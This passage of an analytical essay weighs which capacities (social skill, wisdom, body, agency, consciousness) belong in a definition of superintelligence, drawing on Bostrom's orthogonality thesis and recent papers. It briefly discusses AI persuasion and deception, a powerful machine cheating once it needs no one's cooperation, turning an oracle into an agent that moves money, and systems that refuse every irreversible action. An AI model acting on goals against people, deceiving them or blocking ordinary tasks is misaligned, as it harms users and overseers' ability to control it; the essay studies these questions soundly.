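One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. But even those who did see the arguments changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. A passing remark is probably a weak way to persuade anyone. Velez and colleagues didn't ask people to try the same thing, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse at it than a human would be. It does show that winning arguments is only part of influencing people, which also involves getting them to engage with the subject.

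"Social skills" ordinarily means much more than persuasion, including noticing that a colleague is upset, settling a quarrel and keeping someone's trust for years. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of knowledge about such situations. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests when psychologists first developed them. One question asks what a new employee with unfriendly colleagues should do, and the best of the four answers is to make an effort to talk to people. Choosing that answer is much easier than approaching a group of strangers at lunch, and many of the people in the comparison were students, so the result doesn't show that the models would beat an experienced counsellor.

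There is less evidence about working with others over a long period. The critique of Bostrom in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) suggests that human intelligence came from such cooperation, because people had to model one another to plan together. Cooperation also requires believable promises, which people back with their reputations and with feelings such as guilt, which a machine may not have. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that giving AI agents a fixed set of partners wasn't enough to keep them cooperating. Today's systems can therefore be superhuman at persuading strangers in text without being superhuman at social skill in general.

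### Wisdom

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right" (quoted on organism.earth's *Nick Bostrom*). The description is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what is important.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, as when a parent must choose between a better job and more time with the children, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. Rules of thumb help, but Johnson and colleagues point out in the version published in 2026 that these rules conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". A wise person therefore also needs good judgement about which rule to use, when to ask for help and how much they know. One of the paper's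 examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes more specific habits for AI systems. A system should remember its failures, consider people other than the one making the request, and check whether it can undo an action before taking it. Some of this is easy to test. For example, a tester could tell a system to delete a customer database and see whether it first looks for a backup. The tester would also have to check that the system doesn't refuse every irreversible action, since that would rule out ordinary tasks such as sending an email.

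Wisdom in larger decisions is much harder to score, partly because good advice can turn out badly. Suppose one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. Each would have to advise on about 180 comparable decisions before the gap between them was likely to be twice its standard error. A bank makes that many lending decisions in a week, but governments decide whether to go to war too rarely for advisers to be compared this way.

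Johnson and colleagues suggest scoring the reasoning instead of the result. Testers would give a system detailed dilemmas, and people would rate its answers on criteria chosen in advance, such as whether it admitted uncertainty. This would be a good way to find foolish systems but much less useful for finding one wiser than any human, because the raters might mistake an unusually wise answer for an error. Johnson and colleagues leave open how people would know that AI had become wiser than they are.

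Leaving wisdom out of a definition may make little difference if wisdom means good judgement about how to reach a goal. A system that never noticed the limits of its knowledge would probably fail at running a hospital or a ten-year research project, so a broad performance standard would already exclude it. But the omission makes a large difference if wisdom also means having good goals. According to Johnson and colleagues, most psychological models of wisdom include concern for others and the common good.

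### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. A machine could excel at all three and have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal.

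Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a mind that understood so much to realise that counting sand is pointless, or that hurting people is wrong, and to change its behaviour. Bostrom gives several replies. One draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action, a stronger desire could outweigh them. A machine could also be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths.

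Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physical machines. One of its examples is AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, which predicts and plans the same way whether its reward comes from curing diseases or from counting sand.

Language models may be different because they learn from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they absorb people's values together with their knowledge, since a good answer usually has to be both correct and acceptable. It adds that a language model picks steps towards a goal because they seem plausible, rather than searching through every step that could lead there. This argument gives good reason to expect language models to have more humanlike goals than a sand-counting machine. However, human writing also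 includes the reasoning of swindlers and tyrants, and developers train models further with rewards that may teach them different values. The argument is about what one method of building AI tends to produce, so it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

Another reply is that caring about others is often the smartest policy. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or whose reputation matters, may do best for themselves by putting the common good first. This works well among people of roughly equal power. For example, a shopkeeper who cheats customers loses them. A machine that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have less to lose by cheating.

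If Bostrom is right, a definition that requires good goals would exclude a machine that could outplan every government but whose only goals concerned sand. People who worry about such machines would then need another word for them. Samuel Johnson, the psychologist who led the work on wise machines, says in Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* that nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. His example helps separate intelligence from wisdom, because the toddler's lack of wisdom is a reason to withhold the codes but doesn't make the toddler less smart.

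### Bodies

Many definitions avoid the question of bodies by covering only "cognitive" tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does this, and the "Levels of AGI" grid leaves out physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the word "cognitive" in their definition of general AI, but their superintelligence has to be better at virtually everything people do. Read literally, that would include plumbing and heart surgery, although their report excludes robotics forecasts.

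There are good reasons to leave bodies out of the definition. Nobody thinks a physicist becomes less intelligent after losing the use of her hands. Software can also use many different bodies. Genewein and colleagues point out that one system might control a large swarm of robots spread over great distances.

But physical skill takes more than the right equipment. Bostrom's 2012 paper warns that people underestimate how much thinking goes into seeing and moving, because both come naturally to us. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* points out that the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, covers only verbal ability. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people, but the test doesn't measure whether a machine could use a screwdriver.

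We can separate the mind from the body in a comparison by giving a person and an AI system the same body. Some surgeons already operate by moving controls that guide robotic arms. If an AI system used the same arms and cameras but stitched less well, it would be lacking skill in perception and control, which are reasonable to include in a comparison of minds.

Some people think a body also matters because it is how we come to understand the world. Yuan and Chua give the example of a child who expects a dropped apple to fall without reading any physics. They argue that a model can describe the falling apple without simulating it internally. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews similar criticisms, including the argument that text-based models can't reason as humans do because they learn only from the written traces of human life.

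If a system needs a body to understand the world, systems without one should fail at tasks that depend on that understanding, such as planning how to move a piano down a narrow staircase. A performance test would then exclude them without a separate requirement for a body. If they succeed, it is hard to see why the definition should exclude them. Developers can also give a system some of the experience a body provides, and Bostrom suggested in 1998 that cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply it.

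The word "cognitive" still excludes a lot of work. A system could far outperform people at every desk job while builders, cooks and care workers kept their jobs. People who hear that AI has surpassed humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks" may imagine a much more complete change.

### Agency

An agent chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. The universal intelligence score measures only agents. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous", and O'Neill and colleagues include the possibility that a superintelligence sets its own goals. Yuan and Chua think a system must also learn by acting, and write that prediction and memory otherwise produce only an "inert oracle".

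An oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that thinking and acting can be separated in this way. Every animal that can plan can also start an action, but a language model can reason in depth and then do nothing, so the connection between thinking and acting may be an accident of evolution. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5* also treat being goal-directed as separate from being better at thinking.

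Bostrom's 1998 definition would allow an oracle to qualify, since it doesn't require the intellect to act. Yudkowsky and Soares require skill at steering events as well as predicting them. A tester could measure an oracle's skill at steering by asking it for plans and having people carry them out. If companies that followed its plans reliably outperformed those run by the best executives, it would be odd to deny that the system could steer events.

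An oracle would do worse at some things. It wouldn't warn anyone about a cracked dam unless somebody asked about it. It would also depend on people to run experiments and report the results, so it might fall short of the tenfold speed advantage that Genewein and colleagues require.

However, turning an oracle into an agent can be very easy. Suppose a short program queries the oracle every minute about what a company should do next, then carries out the answer by sending emails and moving money. The oracle and the program together are an agent, although the oracle hasn't changed. If the definition of superintelligence required agency, whether the same model qualified would depend on a few lines of code around it. It makes more sense to judge a system by what it can do when people connect it to ordinary tools.

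An oracle can also affect the world through the people who read its answers. For example, the models that were more persuasive than the debaters only wrote text.

### Consciousness

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling pain. Bostrom's 1998 and 2014 definitions both leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Erler and Müller quote his explanation that the answer might matter a great deal for some moral questions, but that his book is mainly about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

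Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness can't be left out, because nothing can understand without it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching symbols and passes back answers so good that the people outside think he speaks the language. He doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't either. He later argued that a mental state is genuine thought only if it could in principle become conscious.

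A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. His opponents think the man's brain would then be running a second system that did understand, even though he wasn't aware of it. Philosophers still disagree, but both sides can accept that the room's answers are good, so Searle's argument doesn't count against a definition based on performance.

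In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose argued that real intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires awareness, and that no computation can produce awareness. His claim bears on performance because he thought mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a machine following fixed rules could never prove. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain does this with quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Bostrom called this idea implausible in 1998.

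The mathematical results of 2026 don't disprove Penrose's argument, because he never denied that a computer could find proofs by following rules. But they make it much harder to use consciousness to predict what machines will be unable to do. An internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core algorithm for one refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Either that model is conscious, or a system can do mathematics at that level without understanding it, or understanding doesn't require consciousness. Researchers can use the algorithm in all three cases.

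Some researchers avoid the dispute by using new terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions "instrumental knowledge", which is meant to describe what AI systems can do without suggesting that they have human mental states. This seems sensible, since there is no accepted test for machine consciousness. If a definition of superintelligence required consciousness, two systems could behave identically and only one might qualify, with no way to tell which.

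### What is the definition for?

Each of these disputes becomes easier once people say why they want a definition. A capacity belongs in the definition if it is necessary for that purpose. Bostrom follows this rule in his 2012 paper, focusing on prediction and planning because they are most useful for working out what a system would do.

Social skill, wisdom, a body, agency and consciousness matter in very different ways depending on what we want to judge. We might want to judge how dangerous a system is, and in particular whether people could still control it. Or we might want to judge whether a machine is a mind like ours, perhaps because we want to know whether it can suffer or be a real friend.

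| Capacity | Judging danger | Judging whether it is a mind like ours |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill | Include persuasion, deception and coordination | Include caring about other people; winning arguments isn't enough |
| Wisdom | Include good judgement about means, but not good goals | Include concern for others |
| Body | Leave out, if people or machines will act for the system | Disputed, because human feelings such as hunger depend on a body |
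| Agency | Include what the system can do once connected to tools | Include having desires of its own |
| Consciousness | Leave out | Include |

The table's entry on goals is the most important one for judging danger. A system's goals greatly affect how dangerous it is, but people need to assess them separately from its abilities, because a definition that required good goals would exclude the most dangerous systems. The definition can leave out consciousness because a system that emptied every bank account in a country would do the same damage whether or not it felt anything. A system that lacks some of the capacities in the table isn't necessarily safe, since a single ability can be dangerous by itself.

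Consciousness is probably the most important capacity for judging whether a machine is a mind like ours, and being far better than humans doesn't matter. A four-year-old child has a mind like ours but couldn't beat an expert at anything. People would also have to be careful about what they took as evidence. Yuan and Chua describe how a system that remembers its users and keeps a consistent identity encourages them to become attached to it and treat it as having moral status. A memory file and some careful training could produce those features without the system experiencing anything.
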